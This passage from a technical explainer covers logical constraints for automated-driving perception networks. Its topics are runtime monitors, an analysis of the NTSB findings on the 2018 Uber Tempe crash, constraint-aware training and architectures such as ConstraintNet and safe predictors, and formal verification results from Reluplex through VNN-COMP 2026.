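The backward rule raises a false alarm in frame 2, when the child comes into view, and reveals the missed detection only in frame 5, once the detector has found her again. If the detector had never found her again, the rule would never have raised an alarm for the missed detection. The forward rule detects the gap immediately, in frame 4, which makes it more useful for braking. However, it would also raise a false alarm if the child walked back behind the van. To avoid that, the developers would have to add a precondition that nothing hides her, and the monitor would need a scene graph or a depth measurement to check it.

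Both rules also depend on the tracker, the program that links boxes belonging to the same object across frames. If the tracker gave the child a new identity in frame 6, both rules would report an error even though the detector had found her in both frames.

Another rule in *PerceMon* requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent of its area. The rule is stricter at lower frame rates. A person 0.8 metres wide in the image can move sideways by at most 70 percent of that width, or 0.56 metres, between frames. At ten frames a second the limit is 5.6 m/s, which a sprinting teenager can exceed, while at 30 frames a second it is 16.8 m/s. The car's own turning also shifts every box, and this shift counts towards the limit.

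The printed formula for this rule appears to contain a mistake. For each object o, it requires that

there is an o′ in the previous frame such that: o = o′ ⇒ overlap(o, o′) ≥ 0.3

An "if … then" statement is true when its first part is false, so any other object in the previous frame satisfies the formula. If a pedestrian's box jumps across the image while a parked car is in view, the parked car makes the formula true and the monitor does not report the jump. Replacing "there is an o′" with "for every o′" gives the intended rule. Developers could find such errors by checking whether the monitor reports a track that breaks the rule.

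Balakrishnan and colleagues connected the monitor to the driving simulator CARLA, the object detector YOLO and a tracker. They simulated a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing, and added 1 to 10 other vehicles. With two objects in view, checking a frame took about 0.007 milliseconds. With ten, it took 0.54 milliseconds for the consistency rule and 0.63 for the overlap rule, both less than 1% of the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second. But checking time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule refers to at once, so a rule about groups of people could take much longer. They measured only speed, so the experiment does not show how many detector errors the rules would find or how often they would raise false alarms.

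In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) present spatio-temporal perception logic, a related language for checking recorded data. They argue that judging a vision system mainly frame by frame is inadequate when it is part of an automated vehicle. Some of their checks don't need correct answers, so developers could run them on unlabelled recordings. They also identify a part of the language for which checking time grows only polynomially, much more slowly than exponentially. After each test drive, developers could check the recordings against rules too complex for a car to check in operation.

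### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the vehicle's software had computed. The software relied heavily on context. The car drove only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, and the maps included kerbs, road markings and buildings. The software used an object's class and location to predict where the object would go.

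The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) until the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
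| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary. When her classification briefly stayed the same, it relied on a goal typical of that class. It expected anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, but she was walking across it.

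The software also made an assumption about crosswalks, and accounts differ on what it affected. Streetsblog (2019) quoted an NTSB statement that the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Insurance Journal's headline, *Uber's Self-Driving Car That Killed Pedestrian Lacked Tech to Detect Jaywalkers* (2019), is similar. The final NTSB report has almost the same sentence, but it attributes both the wrong class and the wrong predicted path to the missing crosswalk.

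The same report's description of the design supports only the second half of that sentence. The software classified objects by combining lidar, radar and camera data, and the report mentions no role for crosswalks in this step. Crosswalks appear in the next step, path prediction, where the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, if it continually classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes the same design. In its analysis, the NTSB also states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which Uber added to path prediction after the crash. The assumption therefore very probably affected the predicted path and not the class.

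The missing jaywalking goal played a less direct role in the crash than the headlines suggest. The NTSB lists it as one of three reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the wrong classification and the lost tracking history. But the crosswalk rule applied to pedestrians, and the software never classified Herzberg as one, so adding the goal alone might have changed nothing. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. That version combined several changes, so the simulation does not show how much the new goal contributed.

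Some of the constraints described above could have exposed the problem. One ROAD-R rule requires anyone pushing an object to be labelled a pedestrian, and the data set's definition of pushing includes bicycles. The rule would have corrected her classification only if the software had recognised that she was pushing the bicycle. A rule that required her to stay in view would have helped little, because the sensors kept detecting her.

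The assertion about changes of class looks more promising. It allows one change in three seconds, and by 4.2 seconds before impact the class had changed twice. The car was then about 80 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, given the system's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. An alarm would have been useful only if the car had responded to it, for instance by slowing down for any nearby object with an unstable class. Such a response would also cause needless braking. Uber was already worried about false alarms, so its software held back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, and in Tempe that second began 1.2 seconds before impact.

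No constraint on the perception software would have addressed everything that went wrong. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene, was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight. The software was designed not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent a crash, even though hard braking would have reduced the speed of impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency brake during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that brake active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

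### What is usual, lawful and possible

"Pedestrians cross at crosswalks" can mean that pedestrians usually cross there, that the law requires them to, or that they never cross elsewhere. The third meaning is false, and people at Uber knew this. Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Developers need to decide which meaning they intend before they formalise a rule, because each needs a different form.

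Only limits on what is possible, such as the 15 m/s limit on running speed, should become hard constraints, and they should allow for measurement error.

Habits need probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the people who stand at the kerb away from a crosswalk step out in front of an approaching car. Suppose also that a step towards the lane is 50 times as common among those who go on to cross as among those who do not. When the system observes such a step, it can update the odds:

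odds of crossing = 2/98 · 50 ≈ 1.02

The probability of crossing rises from 2 to about 50 percent, which is ample reason to slow down. If the developers had encoded the habit as "never", the starting odds would be zero, and no observation could change the prediction because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The starting probability should come from counts in the operating domain.

Laws describe what people ought to do. In logic, "p ought to use the crosswalk" does not imply "p uses the crosswalk", and expressing the difference requires an additional operator for obligation. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, partly because their logic had no such operator and real pedestrians might break the rule.

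A legal rule is useful as a constraint on the car's own behaviour. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. This duty applies whether or not the pedestrian is crossing lawfully, so a car that predicts only lawful crossings may fail to meet it. Laws also differ between places. In Britain, pedestrians may cross most roads wherever they like, so a prediction based on Arizona's rule would have no legal basis there.

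The same distinctions help in choosing X for the rule about distance from the road. In the 50 km/h example, a person moving at 15 m/s could cover 34 metres before the car stopped. The braking system does not need to respond for the moment to a pedestrian who is farther than that from the car's path, plus a margin for measurement error, and this holds whatever pedestrians usually do. A smaller X, such as 5 metres, can only make a detection or a crossing less probable, so the car should still include the person in its calculations.

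## Building constraints into training and architecture

A checking program applies a constraint after the network has produced an output, but developers can also apply constraints while they build the network. They can add a penalty for violations during training. A penalty can express many kinds of rule, but it only makes violations rarer. Developers can also design the last layer so that the network cannot produce a violation. The constraint then holds for every input, even before training, but only some rules can be built in this way.

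### Turning a rule into a penalty

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. To encourage a constraint, developers add a second term:

total loss = error on the labels + λ · penalty for violations

The factor λ determines how much label accuracy the training will give up to avoid violations, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

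For networks that output probabilities, Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed a penalty called semantic loss in 2018. It treats the outputs as independent, calculates the probability p that they satisfy the rule, and sets the penalty to −ln p. Take the ROAD-R rule that anyone pushing an object is a pedestrian. Suppose a network looks at a woman pushing a bicycle and gives "pushing an object" a probability of 0.8 and "pedestrian" only 0.3. The outputs break the rule if the first label is true and the second is false:

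probability of a violation = 0.8 · (1 − 0.3) = 0.56

penalty = −ln(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82

Raising "pedestrian" to 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.08. Lowering "pushing an object" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.07, but the network would then be wrong about both labels. Training still needs correct labels because the right change and the wrong one reduce the penalty by almost the same amount.

Rules about time need a penalty for a whole sequence. At each step, the penalty for a comparison a ≤ b can be max(a − b, 0), and the penalty for "always" can be the largest penalty at any step. For example, a detector may be required never to overstate a pedestrian's distance by more than 3 metres. If it overstates the distance by 1, 4 and 2 metres in three successive images, the penalties are 0, 1 and 0, so the sequence gets a penalty of 1.

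Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, because it has a kink where its derivative is undefined:

max_γ(a, b) = γ · ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

The approximation improves as γ shrinks. For the three images, the formula gives a penalty of 1.22 when γ is 0.5 and 1.00 when γ is 0.1.

They defined the temporal logic and the penalty in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They then proved that the penalty tends to zero as γ shrinks if and only if the sequence obeys the rule. Isabelle generated the training code from these definitions, which reduces the risk of programming errors. Chevallier and Whyte had found such errors in an earlier system, whose code defined "not equal" differently from its paper and left out part of the penalty for "until".

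### Why zero penalty proves nothing about new inputs

The theorem covers only the sequence for which the program calculates the penalty. Suppose a rule requires a positive output for every positive input, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The function F(x) = x − 0.5 returns 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so its penalty is zero, but it breaks the rule for an input of 0.2, where it returns −0.3. Similarly, a detector can satisfy the 3-metre constraint on every training image and break it on a new one. Fresh test cases, unlike the training penalty, can bound how often this happens.

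Making the rule a condition of the optimisation doesn't guarantee that the network will follow it on new inputs either. Brosowsky (2023), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, describes an earlier method that trained a body-pose network to predict left and right arms of equal length. The method performed about as well as a penalty, but it could not ensure equal arm lengths in new images.

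### ConstraintNet

To get a guarantee, developers can replace the network's last layer with a formula that can only produce permitted outputs. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, call their version of this idea ConstraintNet. In its main form, the permitted outputs make up a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as an interval, a triangle or a pyramid. The network produces one score z for each vertex v, and the last layer turns the k scores into weights and averages the vertices:

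wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_k))

prediction = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_kv_k

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the prediction always lies inside the polytope.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that other sensors have narrowed a pedestrian's position to a triangle on the ground. Its corners are 1 metre left of the car's centre line and 18 metres ahead, 1 metre right and 18 metres ahead, and on the centre line 21 metres ahead. The network's scores are 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

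sideways: 0.5 · (−1) + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = −0.2 metres

ahead: 0.5 · 18 + 0.3 · 18 + 0.2 · 21 = 18.6 metres

Scores of −50, 0 and 50 would put the pedestrian almost exactly at the third corner, which is still permitted, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

The triangle can change with every image. If it moved 2 metres farther away and the weights stayed the same, the prediction would also move 2 metres, even though the pedestrian had not moved. The network therefore also receives the triangle's corners as input. During training, Brosowsky and colleagues pair each labelled image with different regions that contain the correct answer, so the network learns to give the same answer for all of them.

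If the permitted region is not convex, the average of two permitted positions can fall outside it. On an L-shaped pavement, for example, the average can lie in the road. Developers can divide such a region into triangles, have the network make a prediction in each, and use the prediction from the triangle to which the network assigns the highest probability of containing the answer. The network learns to assign these probabilities, so it can select the wrong triangle.

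### The vehicle-following controller

Brosowsky tested ConstraintNet in a simulator on the task of following another vehicle at a safe distance. Ten times a second, the network receives the speeds, the accelerations and the gap between the vehicles, and outputs an acceleration for its own car. An ordinary program first calculates which accelerations to permit. It assumes that the vehicle ahead may suddenly brake at 8 m/s². It also assumes that the following car may accelerate at 3 m/s² for half a second before it brakes at 7 m/s². The smallest safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that difference is negative. With both vehicles at 50 km/h, it is

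24.24 − 12.06 = 12.18 metres

At this gap or less, the program permits only full braking. At larger gaps, the upper limit on acceleration rises gradually. The permitted accelerations form an interval, which is a polytope with two vertices, so the network needs only two weights.

The networks learned by trial and error, with rewards for keeping a two-second gap and for a comfortable ride. Training lasted a million steps, or almost 28 hours of simulated driving. Brosowsky trained six networks for each method and tested each network in 100 episodes of up to five minutes.

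| Method | Average error in the time gap | Episodes ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.29 s | 7 percent |
| Outputs cut off at the interval's limits after the network | 0.52 s | 0 |
| The same cut-off as the network's last layer | 0.82 s | 0 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.52 s | 0 |

Rewarding safety did not fully prevent crashes in the unconstrained networks, whose reward had to balance safety against comfort. When Brosowsky removed the reward for comfort, their crash rate during training fell almost to zero, but they still crashed occasionally. The interval constraint ruled out unsafe accelerations whatever the reward.

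All three methods that respected the interval avoided crashes, so the safety came from the interval and not from ConstraintNet's design. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the 2020 paper, reports that ConstraintNet improved performance on this task. In the thesis, ConstraintNet learned fastest and most steadily, but its final gap error was no better than with simple clipping, which works much like a shield around a trained controller.

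The absence of crashes is also limited evidence of safety on real roads, because the simulator satisfied the assumptions behind the interval. Vehicles that cut in always appeared beyond the smallest safe gap, and the program calculated the interval from the simulator's own speeds and distances. Real drivers sometimes cut in closer, sensors have errors, and a wet road may not allow braking at 7 m/s².

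### Projecting an output onto the permitted set

Clipping is the simplest case of projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. If z is the network's raw output and C is the permitted set, then

prediction = the y in C with the smallest ‖y − z‖

Outputs that are already permitted stay as they are.

Projection can slow down learning. Suppose the permitted distances run from 0 to 80 metres, the true distance is 60, and the raw output is 95. The projection layer returns 80, as it would if the raw output were 94. Small changes to the network don't change the loss, so the training algorithm can't use this example to improve the network. ConstraintNet's weighted average always responds to a change in the scores, though only slightly once one weight is close to one.

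Projection can also take longer to compute, because finding the nearest point in more than one dimension generally means solving an optimisation problem for each image. Brosowsky compared the methods on photographs of faces. In one task, the network had to mark the nose inside a given triangle. In another, it had to mark the nose and both eyes inside a given box, with the eyes above the nose and the left eye to the left of the right eye.

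| Task | Method | Training time | Time for 19,961 test images | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | No constraint | 20 h 19 min | 32.9 s | 8.02 |
| Nose | ConstraintNet | 12 h 52 min | 34.2 s | 3.03 |
| Nose | Projection | 55 h 29 min | 295.5 s | 3.30 |
| Nose and eyes | No constraint | 53 h 51 min | 32.9 s | 17.42 |
| Nose and eyes | ConstraintNet | 20 h 11 min | 33.7 s | 9.70 |
| Nose and eyes | Projection | 24 h 52 min | 67.5 s | 10.44 |

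ConstraintNet was slightly more accurate than projection and added almost nothing to the running time. But even the slowest case averaged about 15 milliseconds per image, which might be acceptable for a camera that takes ten images a second. The timings depend on the general-purpose solver that Brosowsky used for projection, and some constraints have faster formulas.

The large gain over the unconstrained network is less meaningful because Brosowsky generated every triangle and box around the correct positions, in testing as well as in training. This gave the constrained networks a strong hint about the answer. In a car, the region might not contain the pedestrian.

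### Safe predictors

ConstraintNet needs another program to supply a region for each input. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, instead build in a fixed list of rules with preconditions:

if x is in Aᵢ, then F(x) is in Bᵢ

The method requires each set of permitted outputs Bᵢ to be convex. It trains a separate predictor for every combination of preconditions that can hold at the same time, and restricts each predictor to the outputs that its combination permits. It then blends the predictions according to how close the input is to each Aᵢ.

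Take the earlier rule that the reported distance must be between 0 and 80 metres if the image's brightness is above 20. One predictor obeys the rule and the other is free. A proximity function s is 0 wherever the precondition holds and rises towards 1 as the image gets darker:

F(x) = (1 − s) · obedient prediction + s · free prediction

At a brightness of 25, s is 0, so only the obedient predictor counts. At a brightness of 18, s might be 0.4. If the obedient predictor returns 75 metres and the free one 100, the result is 0.6 · 75 + 0.4 · 100 = 85 metres. This is allowed because the rule's precondition doesn't hold. With several rules, any predictor that doesn't enforce an applicable rule gets a weight of zero. The remaining predictions all lie in the convex set Bᵢ, so their weighted average does too.

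The number of predictors can double with each rule, so ten rules could require 1,024. But many combinations never occur in practice, and the predictors can share most of their layers.

Mell and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified model of a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A large table scores nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb", for every situation, and the system issues the one with the highest score. A neural network can replace the table and use far less memory, but it may give dangerous advice. An advisory is "unsafeable" if no later advisory could prevent a near collision. Earlier researchers had found thousands of cases in which trained networks gave unsafeable advisories.

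The natural rule is that an unsafeable advisory must not have the highest score, but the outputs that satisfy it do not form a convex set. Suppose the first of three advisories is unsafeable. Scores of (5, 9, 1) and (5, 1, 9) are both permitted, but their average is (5, 5, 5), in which the first advisory ties for the highest score. Mell and colleagues therefore required an unsafeable advisory to have the lowest score. The outputs that meet this requirement form a convex set, and the requirement guarantees that the system won't choose an unsafeable advisory as long as a safeable one exists. It also excludes harmless outputs such as (5, 9, 1), for which the system would have chosen the second advisory.

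| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafeable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Standard | 96.87 percent | 0.22 percent |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69 percent | 0 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Standard | 93.89 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78 percent | 0 |

The stricter rule did not clearly reduce accuracy, although the results come from a single split of the data and only two of the possible previous advisories. The network needed 30 predictors and grew from 270 to 2,880 nodes, but it is still far smaller than the original table.

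### Which constraints fit

These methods suit constraints that a program can turn into a region of allowed outputs before the network produces its output. A range of distances becomes an interval, the rule that pedestrians are within X metres of the road becomes a set of polygons on a map, and a 15 m/s limit on running speed becomes a region around the person's last position. ConstraintNet can also cap a probability by multiplying it by an upper limit.

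Constraints that have exceptions are risky to build into a network's architecture. For example, developers might cap the probability of "pedestrian" at 0.3 behind shop windows, in a car that brakes only at 0.5 or above. If the system wrongly places a passer-by behind the glass, the car will not brake for that person, whatever the image shows. Penalizing violations during training is safer for such constraints, because the network can still give a high probability in an exceptional case.

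Safe predictors are unsuited to most pattern-based constraints on images, because a safe predictor has to calculate whether its precondition holds. This is easy for "brightness above 20", but the grounding problem makes it hard for "the image shows two legs and a torso". The face experiment shows that safe predictors do work for simple geometric relations between reported body parts.

Population constraints don't fit either, because no single output can violate them. Developers could add a penalty when the average predicted height in a training batch is too far from 1.70 metres, but this would encourage errors whenever a batch contained many children.

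### Permitted and still wrong

A distance between 0 and 80 metres can still be wrong, whether a separate program checks the range or the network guarantees it. In the vehicle-following experiment, a ConstraintNet with 64 neurons per layer never crashed, but its average gap error was 2.16 seconds, worse than that of the larger unconstrained networks.

If a network is guaranteed to satisfy a constraint, it will make an error on any input for which the constraint is false. Brosowsky rotated a portrait by 70 degrees, so that the left eye was lower than the tip of the nose. Because the network had to mark both eyes above the nose, it marked the left eye slightly too high and the nose slightly too low. A pedestrian detector with a built-in rule that heads are above feet would make a similar error for someone who had fallen in the road.

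A built-in constraint can also hide a fault. If a damaged camera made an ordinary detector report a distance of 300 metres, a monitor with an 80-metre limit would raise an alarm. A ConstraintNet with the same limit would report a distance below 80 metres, so the monitor would not raise an alarm. With a projection layer, developers can still record the raw output and see how often the layer corrects it. ConstraintNet has no unconstrained output, so its monitor has to check a different constraint from the one in the network.

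## Checking a trained network before release

A network trained with a penalty can still break its constraint on new inputs, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody has collected. Verification tries to cover every input in a stated set. For a constraint with a precondition and a postcondition, a verification program, or verifier, has to answer one question:

is there an input I such that I ⊨ pre but (I, F(I)) ⊭ post?

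If no such input exists, the network satisfies the constraint. If the verifier finds one, developers can run the network on this counterexample to confirm the violation. The verifier may also reach its time limit before determining whether such an input exists.

### A network with two neurons

The following network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

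ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, so the constraint holds. But nobody can simplify a network with thousands of neurons in this way.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method calculates a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. It therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges do not record that both neurons depend on the same x.

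Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem:

x in [0, 1]: ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is in [0, 1]

x in [−1, 0]: ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]

Neither half allows a value above 1.5, which proves the constraint for every x in the range.

Linear bounds give the same result without a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (−x + 1)/2. Therefore

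y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels because each bound is still a formula in x. The leading verifiers combine bounds of this kind with splitting.

In larger networks, interval arithmetic loses more information with every layer. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates this with a toy network that warns of runway overruns. The network has six inputs between −1 and 1 and four layers of three neurons, and one of its two output scores must always exceed the other. The widest range computed for any neuron grows from about 6 in the first layer to 27, 162 and then 1,054 in the fourth. The computed difference between the scores then ranges from −6,171 to 5,000, so the analysis raises an alarm. But the lower figure would require one neuron in the third layer to have the values 119 and 0 at once. The alarm therefore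 means only that this method cannot rule out a violation.

### Why proofs can take so long

A neuron is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the set under examination. Once a verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is a linear formula that standard software can check quickly. However, n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. In the two-neuron network, the inputs x and −x cannot both be positive, so a verifier can immediately discard one of the four combinations. A network with 300 undecided neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰, and a verifier can finish only if it can discard nearly all of them in large groups.

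*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. But no known method can find a counterexample, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

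Reluplex, the verifier in that paper, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It gives every neuron a provisional value, even if some values contradict one another, then repairs the contradictions one by one. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10 percent of the neurons, the resulting bounds were often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

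The paper's running example is the two-neuron network, with input x between 0 and 1. Reluplex checks whether the output y can lie between 0.5 and 1. It sets y to 0.5, adjusts the neurons to match, and arrives at x = 0.5 without splitting. The paper describes the output as always equal to the input. This is true only for non-negative x, which covers the example's whole range.

### The aircraft networks

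Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

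These inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write preconditions such as "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as simple ranges. The table shows seven of the ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
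| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not reported |
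| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The published times for all ten properties add up to about ten days. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

The researchers did not reject the networks over the 35 violations. They found that the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. They judged this acceptable, so the proof attempt had shown that the constraint was stricter than necessary. Developers of the pedestrian brake should also expect to find constraints that are too strict, and should examine each counterexample before deciding whether to change the network or the constraint.

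### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within a 116-second limit. These include the five questions that Reluplex had left open. Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. The improvement comes partly from better algorithms and partly from the graphics processors that the three programs used.

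The results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on selected benchmarks show how uneven the progress is:

| Network | Questions | Proved | Violated | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
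| Two small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters each | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Six classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The winner handled the largest network in the table easily, while many questions about the tiny transformers remained open. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the input set. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The rows do not measure typical success rates, because the benchmark organisers selected questions in different ways. The transformer set, for instance, leaves out everything that a basic method could prove.

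The YOLO benchmark is the most similar to the pedestrian detector. The property to prove is that the network still detects the same object in at least one box, with sufficient confidence, under any change to the pixels within a small limit. The network takes colour images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the benchmark's proposers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, as with the proofs about handwritten digits.

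These surroundings are very small. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of brightness. The MetaRoom benchmark uses the lowest and highest value each pixel can have as a camera moves in a room, and the task is to prove that the classification stays the same throughout. The winner did so in 93 of 100 cases. However, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, whereas the camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h moves more than a metre between two images.

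### Measuring how often a constraint fails

To check a violation bound, the verifier has to measure the whole set of violating inputs, weighted by how often they occur, rather than just find one counterexample.

Suppose the two-neuron network must satisfy y ≤ 0.5. The input 0.8 violates this constraint, so a verifier could stop there if no exceptions were allowed. To calculate the probability of a violation, the verifier must find all the violating inputs, which are those below −0.5 or above 0.5. The probability is 50 percent if every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely. It is 25 percent if values near zero are more common, with a density of 1 − |x|, even though the network and the violating inputs are the same.

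Verifiers can enclose the probability between two bounds. They divide the inputs into pieces and calculate the output range for each. If the whole range breaks the constraint, the piece counts towards the lower bound. If only part of the range does, the piece is undecided and counts towards the upper bound alone. With equally likely inputs and interval arithmetic, the calculation for the two-neuron network runs as follows:

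| Division of the inputs | Certainly violating | Undecided | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pieces of width 0.4 | 40 percent | 40 percent | 40 to 80 percent |
| Undecided pieces halved | 40 percent | 20 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
| Undecided pieces halved again | 50 percent | None | 50 percent |

A developer who tolerates violations on 30 percent of inputs can stop after the first row, because the network's violation rate is certainly above that limit. A developer who tolerates 49 percent would need all three rows.

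Calculating the exact probability is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). NP problems ask whether a solution exists, while #P problems ask how many there are. The connection with networks follows from a construction that the competition uses to test verifiers. It turns a logical formula with v true-or-false variables into a ReLU network, so that an input of zeros and ones breaks the constraint exactly when it makes the formula true. If each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then

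violation probability = number of solutions / 2ᵛ

If a formula has three variables and five solutions, a random assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies it with probability 5/8. A program that could calculate every such probability exactly could therefore count the solutions of any formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy, as it is for formulas whose clauses each contain only two variables. The problem stays hard with continuous inputs, because a network's first layer can push nearly all values to 0 or 1.

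The bounding method avoids the exact count, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 32 parts gives 32⁵, or about 34 million pieces. The small YOLO detector has 8,112 inputs, and halving each of them would give 2⁸¹¹² pieces. A good program splits only where it helps, but the method still suits controllers with a handful of physical inputs far better than cameras. NNV, one of the competing verifiers, also offers conformal prediction, which works better on large networks.

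All the bounding methods also need a formula for the input distribution. Nobody has one for street scenes, so the developers of the pedestrian detector have to rely on the statistical bounds from sampled encounters.

### When the precondition has no formula

Some constraints on the pedestrian detector are easy to write for a verifier. "Average brightness above 20" is a simple inequality over pixels. The box-size rule involves only outputs, as the box's height times the reported distance must lie between 1,000 and 2,440. But the 3-metre constraint also needs the true distance, which no known formula calculates from the pixels. There is also no known formula for "the image shows a pedestrian", because of the grounding problem.

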